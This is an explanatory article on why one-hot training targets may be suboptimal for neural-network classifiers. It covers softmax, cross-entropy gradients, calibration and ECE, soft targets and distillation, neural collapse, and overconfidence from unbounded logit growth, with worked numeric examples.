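# Why One-Hot Training Targets May Be Suboptimal

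## One-hot labels, softmax and the cross-entropy loss

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into cats, dogs and trucks. Most neural-network classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, usually with a single class each. A one-hot target represents this label as a list of probabilities, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Training adjusts the network to bring its own probabilities close to this list. Since at least 2015, critics have argued that one-hot targets are a poor choice, and many researchers now train on soft targets, which give some probability to more than one class.

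### Logits, softmax and the target

A classification network ends in one number per class, called a logit. Logits are raw scores. They can be negative, they can exceed 1, and they need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If z(k) is the logit for class k, then the probability of class k is

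p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)),

where the sum runs over all classes j.

Suppose a network is given a photograph of a cat and produces logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −2 for truck. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 0.135, which add up to 10.242, so the probabilities are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. These probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, because adding any constant to all three logits multiplies every exponential by the same factor. The gap of 1 between cat and dog makes cat e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as probable as dog, and the gap of 4 between cat and truck makes cat e⁴ ≈ 55 times as probable as truck.

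The one-hot target for this photograph is (1, 0, 0). *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the standard reason for not numbering the classes 1, 2 and 3 instead, which is that the numbers would impose an order that the classes do not have. Dog would sit halfway between cat and truck. One-hot targets avoid this because every pair of classes is the same distance apart (√2, if one treats the targets as points in space). This also means that a cat's target is as far from a dog's as from a truck's.

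### The loss and its gradient

Cross-entropy measures how far the network's probabilities are from the target. Writing q(k) for the target probability of class k, the loss on one example is

L = −Σ q(k) log p(k),

with natural logarithms. When the target is one-hot, q(k) is 0 for every class except the correct one, so all the other terms vanish and the loss is just minus the log of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. For the cat photograph that is −log 0.72, or about 0.33. Had the label been "dog", the same output would have cost 1.33, and had it been "truck", 4.33. The loss shrinks towards 0 as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

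The loss does not depend on how the network divides the remaining 0.28 between dog and truck. If the network output 0.72 for cat, 0.01 for dog and 0.27 for truck, the loss on the photograph would be the same.

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent: it works out how the loss would change if each logit rose slightly, then moves in the direction that reduces it. Substituting the softmax formula into the loss, and using the fact that the target probabilities add up to 1, gives

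L = log Σ exp(z(j)) − Σ q(k) z(k).

The derivative of the first term with respect to z(k) is exp(z(k)) divided by the sum of the exponentials, which is p(k) again. The second term contributes −q(k). The gradient for each logit is therefore

∂L/∂z(k) = p(k) − q(k),

the predicted probability minus the target probability.

For the cat photograph, the gradient is 0.72 − 1 = −0.28 for cat, 0.27 − 0 = 0.27 for dog and 0.01 − 0 = 0.01 for truck. Gradient descent therefore raises the cat logit and lowers the other two, dog much more than truck because dog had a much higher predicted probability. A step of size 1 applied directly to the logits would change them to 2.28, 0.73 and −2.01 and raise the probability of cat from 0.72 to 0.81. In a real network, the step changes the weights that produce the logits, and the chain rule gives the gradient for those weights. Since p(k) and q(k) both lie between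 0 and 1, the gradient on any logit lies between −1 and 1.

The same algebra holds when the target is not one-hot. If the target were (0.8, 0.2, 0), the gradient would be about −0.08 for cat, 0.07 for dog and 0.01 for truck, a much smaller push in the same direction. If the target equalled the network's output, the gradient would be zero and the example would not change the network.

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) used the phrase "soft targets" for the class probabilities that a large trained model outputs and a smaller model learns to match, a procedure the paper named distillation. The phrase and its near-synonym "soft labels" now also cover targets from other sources. Label smoothing produces them by a fixed rule, mixing the one-hot target with a uniform distribution over all classes. They can also come from human annotators. If seven of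 ten annotators call a blurry animal a cat and three call it a dog, the usual practice is to train on the majority label, (1, 0, 0). *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) describes the alternative of using the vote shares, (0.7, 0.3, 0).

### What a test set measures

Developers judge a classifier on a held-out test set, which contains labelled examples that they keep out of training. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* explains that the trained network does not depend on these examples, so its average error on them is a fair estimate of its error on new data from the same source. Its error on the training examples is a biased estimate, usually too low, because the network does depend on them. A network overfits when it fits features of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones, and a gap between its training and test results is the sign of this.

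Accuracy, the most familiar of those results, is the share of test examples on which the network's most probable class is correct. It does not measure how much probability the network gave that class, so researchers also report the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is the cross-entropy loss from the previous section computed on test data against the observed labels. Two networks with the same accuracy can have very different NLLs if one gives its wrong answers a probability of 0.99 and the other gives them 0.5.

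Another measure, calibration, compares a network's confidence with its accuracy. A network's confidence in a prediction is the probability it gives to its chosen class. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a network as perfectly calibrated if, for every value of p, a fraction p of its predictions with confidence p are correct. For example, 80 out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct. A network is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy, and underconfident when its confidence is lower. The same network can be both, at different levels of confidence (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*). Calibration can only be checked over a set of predictions, because a single prediction is either right or wrong.

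To measure calibration, researchers sort test predictions into bins by confidence, then compute the accuracy and average confidence of each bin. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A calibrated network's points fall on the diagonal, and an overconfident network's fall below it. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few predictions. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions.

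ECE = Σ (predictions in bin / all predictions) × |accuracy of bin − average confidence of bin|

Pavlovic works through a toy example with nine predictions and five equal-width bins. The confidences range from 0.51 to 0.92, so the two lowest bins are empty.

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Correct | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 |
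| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 2 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 |

Weighting the gaps by 2/9, 4/9 and 3/9 gives an ECE of about 0.104. A perfectly calibrated network would have an ECE of 0. This network is overconfident in the top bin and slightly underconfident in the middle one. Over all nine predictions, its average confidence is 0.72 and its accuracy is 0.67, so it is overconfident overall.

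*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) identifies two sources of error in binned estimates like this one. Small samples make the averages in each bin unreliable, and errors in opposite directions can cancel within a wide bin. The paper treats the two-class case, but the point is general. For example, the top bin above contains a wrong answer at confidence 0.92 and right answers at 0.85 and 0.83, whose errors partly cancel. Using ten bins instead of five puts the wrong answer in its own bin, and the ECE of the same nine predictions rises to about 0.18.

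A low ECE also doesn't guarantee that a classifier is useful. If seven images in ten are cats, a model that always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 has an ECE of 0 but has learned nothing about images. ECE uses only the top probability, so it is the same whether a network gives its remaining 0.28 to dog or to truck.

### The complaints against one-hot targets

One complaint is that one-hot labels "ignore the class similarity information", as Deng and Zhang (2021) write in *Learning with Retrospection*. A cat looks more like a dog than like a truck, but the label (1, 0, 0) doesn't show this. They add that the resemblance varies from image to image. One cat has a coat like a leopard's and another has a coat like a tiger's, yet both get the same label. Hinton and colleagues had earlier studied the probabilities that trained networks give to wrong answers. A network may give a very low probability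 that a picture of a BMW shows a garbage truck, yet still rate that mistake many times more probable than a carrot. They argued that targets with this kind of detail provide much more information per training example than one-hot targets. *Multimodal Emergency Vehicle Classification via Audio-Visual Transformers and Knowledge Distillation* (2026) illustrates the argument with a recording of a police car, for which a trained audio model might give 0.72 to police car, 0.15 to ambulance, 0.07 to fire engine and 0.06 to road noise, while the one-hot label gives 1 to police car and 0 to the rest.

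A separate complaint, which goes back to *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015), is that one-hot targets make networks overconfident. Softmax gives every class some probability as long as the logits are finite, so a network can approach the target (1, 0, 0) but never reach it. It gets closer only by making the correct logit much larger than all the others, and the loss keeps falling as that gap grows. Szegedy and colleagues argued that wide gaps, combined with a gradient that never exceeds 1 in size, leave the network less able to adapt, and they put this down to the model becoming "too confident about its predictions". They reported error rates but did not measure calibration. In more recent teaching material, Valdenegro-Toro explicitly lists cross-entropy with one-hot labels among the causes of miscalibration, because it pushes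 predicted probabilities towards 1 even where the prediction may be wrong.

The remaining complaint, that one-hot targets cause overfitting, comes from the same passage of Szegedy and colleagues. They wrote that a network that learns to give full probability to the labelled class on every training example "is not guaranteed to generalize". *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) similarly argues that training drives the correct class's logit towards plus infinity and the others towards minus infinity, which can lead to overfitting.

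According to Deng and Zhang, one-hot labels may cause overfitting or overconfidence, especially when examples in different classes resemble each other. The labels' lack of information about similarity between classes would then help explain both problems. Their solution was to build soft targets from the network's own outputs earlier in training.

The connection between these complaints is a hypothesis, and each could hold without the others. A network might learn from the photographs alone that cats resemble dogs, in which case it would lose little by training on labels that omit the resemblance. A network might also be badly overconfident on test images and still classify them more accurately than a better calibrated one. Similarly, a remedy for one problem may not fix another. Label smoothing lowers the target probability for the correct class below 1, which may help with overconfidence,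 but it gives dog and truck equal shares of the probability it takes from cat, so it adds no information about which classes are alike.

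## What a one-hot label leaves out and what a network can recover

With a one-hot label, the loss on a photograph of a cat depends only on the probability the network gives to cat. A network that outputs 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.05 for truck therefore has the same loss (−log 0.70 ≈ 0.357) as one that outputs 0.70 for cat, 0.05 for dog and 0.25 for truck.

Against the soft target (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), the network that leans towards dog has a loss of 0.746 and the one that leans towards truck has a loss of 1.068. The gap of 0.322 is 0.20 × log 5, where 0.20 is how much dog's target probability exceeds truck's and 5 is the factor by which the two networks' probabilities differ on each of those classes.

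The two targets also produce different gradients. With the soft target, the dog-leaning network's gradient is zero. The truck-leaning network's gradient is −0.20 for dog and 0.20 for truck, so gradient descent raises its dog logit and lowers its truck logit. With the one-hot target, gradient descent lowers both logits in both networks, and in the dog-leaning network it most strongly lowers the logit for dog, the class that most resembles a cat.

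### Labels as random draws

The omission matters less if labels vary. Suppose the photograph is blurry and its conditional class distribution p(y|x), the true probability of each class given the image, is (0.70, 0.25, 0.05). Suppose also that its label is a random draw from this distribution, so that it comes out as "cat" 70% of the time, "dog" 25% and "truck" 5%. Let q(k) stand for the true probability of class k and p(k), as before, for the network's output. The loss is −log p(k) when the draw is class k, so the average loss over draws is

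Σ q(k) × (−log p(k)) = −Σ q(k) log p(k),

which is the cross-entropy against the soft target q. For the dog-leaning network, the loss is 0.357 when the label is cat, 1.386 when it is dog and 2.996 when it is truck. Weighting these by 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 gives 0.746, the same figure as before. The truck-leaning network averages 1.068. One-hot labels do distinguish the two networks, then, provided that the occasional "dog" and "truck" labels turn up in the right proportions.

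The average loss is lowest when the network's output equals q. Any other output p adds Σ q(k) log(q(k)/p(k)) to this loss. Since log t ≤ t − 1, the negative of this sum satisfies Σ q(k) log(p(k)/q(k)) ≤ Σ q(k) (p(k)/q(k) − 1) = Σ p(k) − Σ q(k) = 0. The added loss is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if p = q. By this argument, a network trained on enough one-hot labels drawn at random from q would learn the right probability for dog, even though no target contained it.

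Random labels do make training noisier. On a single draw, the gradient for the logits is the output minus the one-hot target. The average over draws is p − q, the gradient of the soft target. Individual draws scatter around this average, and the variance for logit k is q(k)(1 − q(k)), as for any event with probability q(k). Adding up over the classes gives a total extra variance of

1 − Σ q(k)².

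*Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) states both results as a single proposition. For the blurry photograph, the extra variance is 1 − (0.49 + 0.0625 + 0.0025) = 0.445. It would be 0 if the label were certain. With three classes, its maximum is 2/3, which occurs when all three are equally probable.

For the truck-leaning network, the variance of 0.445 is large compared with the error that the gradient has to correct. The squared length of the average gradient is 0.20² + 0.20² = 0.08, less than a fifth of the variance. Averaging over independent labels divides the variance by the number of labels, so it takes six labels to bring it below 0.08, whereas a soft target gives the correct gradient in a single step.

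### The variance argument for soft targets

Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021) used this kind of noise to argue for soft targets in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*. Developers want a network with a low expected loss on new examples, but they can only estimate that loss by averaging over a training set. The estimate is right on average with either randomly drawn one-hot labels or p(y|x) as the targets, but it varies less from one training set to the next with p(y|x).

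Soft targets reduce the variance of the loss by removing the variation that comes from drawing a label. With one-hot labels, the dog-leaning network's loss on the blurry photograph is 0.357, 1.386 or 2.996 depending on the draw, with a variance of 0.46. With the soft target, the loss is always 0.746. Soft targets don't reduce the variation that comes from which photographs happen to be in the training set. Zheng and Yang (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching*, note that the result follows directly from the law of total variance, which splits the variance of the loss into a part between photographs and a part between label draws for the same photograph.

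Menon and colleagues prove that the variance stays the same in only two cases. Either the label is certain for every image, or the network has the same loss on every class an image could belong to, so it makes no difference which label is drawn.

They tested the argument on an artificial problem where they knew p(y|x) exactly. They drew points in ten dimensions from two overlapping clouds and trained a linear classifier on either one-hot labels or the true probabilities. The clouds overlap so much that even the best possible classifier gets only about 79% of points right. Across 100 repetitions at each training-set size, the true probabilities gave noticeably better accuracy when there were few examples. The gap narrowed with more examples, as the theory predicts, because the variance of an average shrinks as the number of examples grows.

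Zheng and Yang object that a less variable loss does not by itself explain better accuracy. The two networks at the start of this section have losses that differ by 0.322, but they are wrong equally often because both choose "cat". To connect loss to accuracy, Zheng and Yang cite an earlier result that the cross-entropy with p(y|x) puts an upper limit on the error rate. A version of it is easy to derive. If a network's top class is not the label, the label has a probability of at most 0.5, so the loss on that example is at least log 2, or 0.69. The average loss is then at least 0.69 times the error rate. This limit is loose. For the blurry photograph it is 0.746/0.69, which is more than 1, while the actual error rate is 0.30. Lower cross-entropy therefore lowers the limit on the error rate, but a small difference in loss is weak evidence about which of two networks is more accurate.

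Nobody knows p(y|x) in practice, so soft targets only approximate it. Menon and colleagues bounded the error of a loss that uses approximate targets. One term in their bound shrinks as the training set grows, but another depends on how far the targets are from p(y|x) and does not shrink. In this analysis, more training data averages out the noise in one-hot labels but does not remove the error from poor soft targets.

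To check this, they distorted the true probabilities for the two clouds, using a parameter α, without changing which class was more probable. Values of α below 1 made the targets more extreme, and values above 1 moved them towards 0.5. A true probability of 0.70, for example, became about 0.95 at α = 1/8 and almost exactly 0.50 at α = 8. All of these targets gave the correct class the higher probability equally often, but student accuracy was highest at α = 1, where the targets were the true probabilities, and fell on either side. More recently, *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) analyses the steps of gradient descent and finds that targets closer to the true probabilities make the student's learning less variable and, in experiments, the student more accurate. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), a review, also concludes that the most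 accurate model is not necessarily the best source of soft targets.

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Soft Labels for Knowledge Distillation*, disagree about bias. They treat the one-hot label as the truth about each image, so in their analysis a soft target adds bias but makes the network's outputs vary less when it is trained on different datasets. They assume this reduction in variation, citing earlier experiments, rather than proving it. Menon and colleagues' account seems better for the blurry photograph, because its label of "cat" could have come out differently. For a sharp photograph of a cat, Zhou and colleagues are right that (1, 0, 0) is the truth and that any other target departs from it.

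### Fixed labels and majority votes

The argument that one-hot labels are right on average holds only if a new label is drawn each time the photograph comes up in training. Ordinary datasets store one label per image, so the network trains on the same label in every epoch (a full pass through the training set).

Suppose that of 100 blurry photographs like the one above, 70 are labelled "cat", 25 "dog" and 5 "truck". A network that gives all of them the same output does best with (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), at an average loss of 0.746. But a large network can tell the photographs apart by the background or a scratch on the lens. It can then give nearly 1 to each photograph's own label and bring its training loss close to 0, although such extreme outputs would often be wrong on new photographs. In an experiment with labels drawn from human votes, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found that the test loss against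 those votes rose steadily from 0.503 to 0.669 as they redrew the labels less often, from every epoch to every 50 epochs.

The averaging argument can still hold for ordinary datasets when a network cannot easily tell similar images apart, or has not yet trained long enough to do so. The labels of those images then act like repeated draws for a single image, so how well one-hot training recovers p(y|x) depends on how much the network memorises.

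The argument also fails, for a different reason, when labels come from a majority vote, and more training data does not help. Suppose each annotator independently calls a photograph a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3. A single annotator's label is a draw from this distribution, p(y|x), but the distribution of the majority label moves further from it as annotators are added. The majority label is "cat" 78% of the time with three annotators, 92% with eleven, and practically always with hundreds. With unlimited training data, a network trained on the majority label of eleven annotators would learn a probability of 0.92 for "cat" instead of 0.7.

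Menon and colleagues' distorted targets come close to this case. As α falls towards 0, the target approaches a one-hot label for the more probable class, which a very large group of annotators would choose by majority. Their accuracy results suggest that such labels can worsen class predictions as well as probability estimates, but these results come from a linear classifier on one artificial problem.

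### Ambiguity and similarity

The blurry photograph has a spread-out p(y|x) because a reasonable person could take it for a cat or a dog. Everyone agrees that a sharp photograph of a cat shows a cat, so its p(y|x) is (1, 0, 0), and the one-hot label matches it exactly. The cat still looks more like a dog than like a truck. That resemblance between images, or between classes, exists however certain the label is.

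Critics of one-hot labels often treat the similarity between classes and the true probability of each class as one problem. Liu and JaJa (2020), in *Class-Similarity Based Label Smoothing for Confidence Calibration*, write that a network's output for a dolphin should give seal more probability than rose, because a dolphin is much more like a seal. But if the picture clearly shows a dolphin, the true probabilities of seal and rose are both practically zero. The recommendation makes more sense as a claim about the network's own uncertainty. When a network has trained on few dolphins and is unsure about a new picture, seal is a better second guess than rose, and a target that contains this information may help the network assign sensible probabilities.

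Liu and JaJa built targets that left 0.9 of the probability on the labelled class and divided the other 0.1 among the remaining classes according to their similarity to it. They measured similarity in four ways, ranging from the distance between the raw pixels of images to the distance between the classes' names in a word embedding, a model that places words with related meanings close together. They then compared the calibration of networks trained on different targets, using two image datasets with 100 and 200 classes and three network designs for each.

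| Dataset and network | One-hot | Uniform smoothing | Word-embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 16.40 | 2.41 | 1.68 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 22.96 | 2.35 | 1.74 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 12.17 | 2.77 | 0.72 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, DenseNet | 13.98 | 3.77 | 1.19 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet | 24.95 | 5.24 | 1.23 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet | 22.39 | 12.92 | 4.21 |

The figures are expected calibration errors in percent. Targets based on word similarity beat uniform smoothing in all six comparisons, which is evidence that information about similar classes helps. But uniform smoothing, which contains no such information, accounted for most of the improvement over one-hot labels in all six. The choice of similarity measure also mattered. Targets based on pixel distance did worse than uniform smoothing for the ResNet on CIFAR-100, with errors of about 2.8 against 2.35.

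The variance argument cannot explain a gain of this kind on clear images, because in Menon and colleagues' result the variance reduction is exactly zero when an image's label is certain. Any benefit there must come from giving the network information about the classes that it would not have learned from the training images.

### How the inputs supply similarity

A network learns a good deal about which classes are similar from the images alone. All the classes share every layer except the last, so an internal feature that responds to fur responds to both cats and dogs. The network can therefore represent cats and dogs as similar even though their one-hot labels don't encode any similarity.

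Describe each image by three features that are either present or absent: fur, slit pupils and wheels. The cat has fur and slit pupils, the dog has only fur, and the truck has only wheels. A linear classifier has one weight for each pair of class and feature, and a class's logit is the sum of its weights for the features that are present. All weights start at zero, so every class begins with a probability of 1/3. The classifier takes one gradient step of size 1, adding up the gradients of the three images with their one-hot labels. The weights become

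| Class | Fur | Slit pupils | Wheels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Dog | 1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Truck | −2/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 |

On the cat image, the logits are now 1 for cat, 0 for dog and −1 for truck, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier gives dog almost three times the probability of truck. Training on the dog image raised dog's weight for fur, which the cat image also has. No image with fur had the label "truck", so truck's weight for fur only went down.

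A deep network learns its own features. Images that share many pixels, textures and shapes tend to produce similar activations from the start of training, because the same weights process all of them. This is presumably why Hinton and colleagues' network treated a BMW as more like a garbage truck than a carrot.

One-hot training also works against the class similarity that it lets a network learn. The cat image's gradient is now 0.24 for the dog logit and only 0.09 for the truck logit, so the next steps push the dog logit down harder. Since a deep network can change its features, this could in principle continue until its representation of the training cats no longer favours dog over truck.

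### Neural collapse

Networks do move in that direction if training goes on long enough. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after a network already classifies nearly every training image correctly, as developers commonly do to reduce the loss further. They trained three families of image classifiers on seven standard datasets, from handwritten digits to the thousand classes of ImageNet, always with one-hot labels and cross-entropy. They trained 480 networks in all, most of them to find good learning rates.

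Papyan and colleagues measured the activations of the penultimate layer, the last one before the logits, for every training image. As training continued, the activations of images with the same label drew together around their average, and the averages of different classes moved apart into a regular pattern. Measured from the overall average, the class averages approached equal length and the widest angle that every pair can share. For C classes, the cosine of that angle tends to −1/(C − 1), which gives 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten. The weights that compute each class's logit also lined up with that class's average. Papyan and colleagues called this process neural collapse.

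In a fully collapsed network, the average penultimate-layer features for cats are as far from those for dogs as from those for trucks. The logit for dog on a training cat depends on the angle between the dog and cat averages, which equals the angle between the truck and cat averages, so the network gives dog and truck the same probability. The one-hot targets (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have the same geometry, since subtracting their average leaves three vectors at 120 degrees to each other. Late in training, the penultimate layer comes to reproduce this geometry and lose that of the images.

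The loss of similarity did not usually hurt accuracy. Papyan and colleagues compared test accuracy when the training error first reached zero with test accuracy at the end of training, for 21 combinations of network and dataset. Accuracy rose in 18 of them, and the median change over all 21 was a gain of about 0.35 percentage points. The three falls were all on datasets with a hundred or more classes, and the largest, 2.66 points, was for a DenseNet on ImageNet. Three cases are too few to show whether the larger number of similar classes in those datasets caused the falls, and other networks on the same datasets gained accuracy.

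According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), whether neural collapse appears depends on the loss, the optimisation method and whether the network has more parameters than it needs to fit the data. Even where it appears, it may be confined to the training set. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) repeated the measurements on five datasets, tracking training and test images separately. The spread within classes fell to near zero on the training images in many cases, but not all, and never did so on the test images. A network can therefore still represent new cats that look like dogs differently from other new cats, even after it represents all the training cats almost identically.

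Hui and colleagues also tested whether collapse makes it harder for a network to learn a later task. They merged eight types of image into two classes, "objects" and "animals", and trained networks on those two labels. They saved copies during training, then trained each copy further to tell the eight types apart. Copies with more collapse on the training images did worse on the eight-way task. The same happened with handwritten digits when they first trained networks to tell odd from even. This is the most direct evidence that prolonged training on labels without finer distinctions destroys useful information, but both experiments use very coarse labels, and the effect may be weaker with the usual ten or a hundred classes.

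### Structure that survives collapse

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) arbitrarily paired the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and trained a network on only the five resulting labels. Aeroplanes and dogs shared one label, for example, and cats and ships another. By the usual measures, the network's activations collapsed into five clusters. But the small variation remaining within each cluster separated the two original classes, even after 1,000 epochs.

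To measure how much had survived, Yang and colleagues split each of the five groups in two with a clustering algorithm, then trained a linear classifier on the resulting ten labels. The classifier was correct on more than 93% of test images, about the same as a network of the same design trained on all ten original labels. Yang and colleagues supplied the number of original classes and matched each recovered group to whichever class name gave the best score, but the separation itself came from the images.

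The pairs in that experiment had little in common, so separating them was easy. With CIFAR-100's official groupings, which put related things under one label, the network kept some types apart and mixed others. It mixed bicycles with motorcycles but kept both separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. It also mixed crabs with lobsters. The separation depended on how similar the images were, in a way that people would recognise.

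In a companion experiment, training on one-hot labels weakened a similarity between classes that was present in the images, but did not erase it. Yang and colleagues split each CIFAR-10 class at random into two, so that half of the cats had one label and half had another. The twenty one-hot labels are all equally far apart, and full collapse would put the two groups of cats as far from each other as from trucks. Early in training, the activations instead formed ten clusters, one for each original class. By the end, the two halves of each class had separated, but they remained closer to each other than to the other classes.

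Gradient descent also provably produces this kind of structure in a simplified setting, a network with one hidden layer whose inputs come from four clouds of points with two labels between them. Under certain conditions on the size of the data and the noise, the hidden layer keeps clouds with the same label apart, because its units align more with the centres of the clouds than with the noise in individual points. The result does not automatically extend to deep networks. In the experiments, the fine structure appeared in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG networks, and its strength varied with the training settings.

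### Comparison with human judgements

A network may retain similarities between classes that differ from the ones people see. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) compared the two in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, using 1.46 million answers from 5,301 people. For each answer, a person saw images of three different objects, such as a cat, a dog and a candelabra, and picked the odd one out. For networks, the researchers found the two images with the most similar activations and counted the third as the odd one out. Random guessing would match people's answers a third of the time, and the best possible score is about 67% because people often disagree with each other.

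Networks that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately did not match people's similarity judgments noticeably better, and the correlation between the two scores across all the networks was only 0.099. When the researchers built the questions from CIFAR-100's official groupings of classes instead of human answers, the correlation with accuracy was high. Better classifiers therefore represent which types of object belong together in a conventional taxonomy. People's sense of similarity includes more than that, and classification accuracy is a poor predictor of whether a network shares it.

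Networks of identical design agreed with people to quite different degrees depending on their loss function, while the design itself made almost no difference. In networks trained with ordinary softmax cross-entropy, the logits matched human answers better than the penultimate layer did.

The researchers then fitted a linear transformation to the activations, using some of the human answers, and tested it on objects not used in the fitting. Agreement rose substantially, and also rose on two other sets of human similarity judgements collected with a different task. This suggests that much of the missing similarity information was present in the activations but carried too little weight. The information was easier to recover for some concepts than others. Networks represented food and animals well, but sports equipment and objects associated with royalty poorly.

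Networks trained on images with accompanying text agreed with people much better than networks trained on ImageNet alone. Richer targets are one possible reason, since a caption can describe an object in many more ways than a class label can. But networks trained on larger and more varied classification datasets also did much better, so at least part of the gain can come from the images and the range of classes rather than from the form of the target.

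## Why training on one-hot labels makes networks overconfident

A network trained on one-hot labels with a softmax can always lower its loss on a training example by widening the gap between the correct logit and the others, no matter how well it already classifies that example. Most explanations of overconfidence start from this fact.

### A loss with no minimum

Suppose a classifier has ten classes and the correct logit is higher than each of the other nine by the same gap, g. The softmax then gives the correct class a probability of

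p = 1 / (1 + 9e^(−g)),

and the loss is log(1 + 9e^(−g)). At a gap of 5 the probability is 0.943 and the loss is 0.059. At a gap of 10 they are 0.9996 and 0.0004. No finite gap brings the loss to 0.

The gradient shrinks along with the loss, so the gap grows more and more slowly. A gradient step of size 1 on the logits raises the correct logit by 1 − p and lowers each of the others by (1 − p)/9. The gap g therefore grows by (10/9)(1 − p), which is about 10e^(−g) once the gap is wide. Adding up these steps gives a gap of about log(10t) after t steps.

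| Gap | Probability of correct class | Loss | Steps to get there from a gap of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.059 | about 20 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.0004 | about 2,200 |
| 15 | 0.999997 | 0.000003 | about 330,000 |

With a soft target, the gaps between logits stop growing. For the target (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), the gradient is zero when the first logit is log(0.70/0.25) ≈ 1.03 above the second and log(0.70/0.05) ≈ 2.64 above the third. Widening either gap further raises the loss.

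Training changes weights that all images share. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, doubling all the last-layer weights doubles every logit and every gap between logits. This lowers the loss on every training image without changing any predictions. It also doubles the logits on new images, including those the network gets wrong.

Suppose a network outputs logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −2 for truck on each of 100 new photographs, 72 of which show cats. Its confidence is 0.72, so it is calibrated on these photographs. If its weights double, the logits become 4, 2 and −4 and its confidence rises to 0.88. If its weights grow fivefold, its confidence rises to 0.99, but it still classifies only 72 of the 100 photographs correctly.

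This argument applies only to networks that can fit all their training labels. If a few training images remain misclassified, their loss rises as the weights grow, and at some finite weight size this increase cancels the drop in loss on the other images. Large networks can usually fit every label, so the argument applies to them.

### How fast the weights grow

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved a version of this for linear classifiers. They assumed that the training data are linearly separable, which means that some choice of weights classifies every example correctly, and that gradient descent takes small steps of fixed size. The loss then goes to 0 and the length of the weight vector goes to infinity. After t steps the weights are

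w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is a fixed vector and, for almost all datasets, the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded. The weights therefore keep growing, but their direction settles down to that of ŵ.

The vector ŵ is the maximum-margin separator, which keeps the nearest training examples as far as possible from the boundary between the classes. An example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially with its distance from the boundary, so only the nearest examples still affect the weights late in training. A linear classifier's predicted classes depend only on the direction of its weights, but its confidence also depends on their length. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts linear classification with linear regression, where finite weights can fit the training data exactly.

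Soudry and colleagues extended the result to cross-entropy with several classes. For deep networks, they proved it only in special cases, such as training a single layer while the others stay fixed. They also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs without regularisation.

| Epoch | Length of last-layer weights | Training loss | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% |
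| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% |

The weights only doubled in length while the training time grew 80-fold. Even when a network has no finite optimum, its weights can stay moderate in size for any practical length of training. How overconfident it becomes therefore depends on how quickly it fits its training data, how long it trains and what else limits the size of its weights.

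"Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision", the 2015 paper that introduced label smoothing, argues that wide gaps between logits may also make a network slow to correct its mistakes. Suppose the truck logit is 20 higher than the cat logit on an image labelled "cat". The gradient is about −1 for the cat logit and 1 for the truck logit, so a step of size 1 narrows the gap by about 2, and the network needs around ten such steps to change its answer. With a gap of 5, it would need about three. The paper offered this argument as intuition and did not test it separately from the effect of label smoothing on error.

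### The networks of 2017

Overconfidence became a standard concern in 2017, when Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer LeNet, a 1998 design, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 image classification. The LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.5%, against 4.9% for the LeNet.

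Both networks learned from the same labels, so something else must explain the difference. Guo and colleagues varied four features of the networks and their training.

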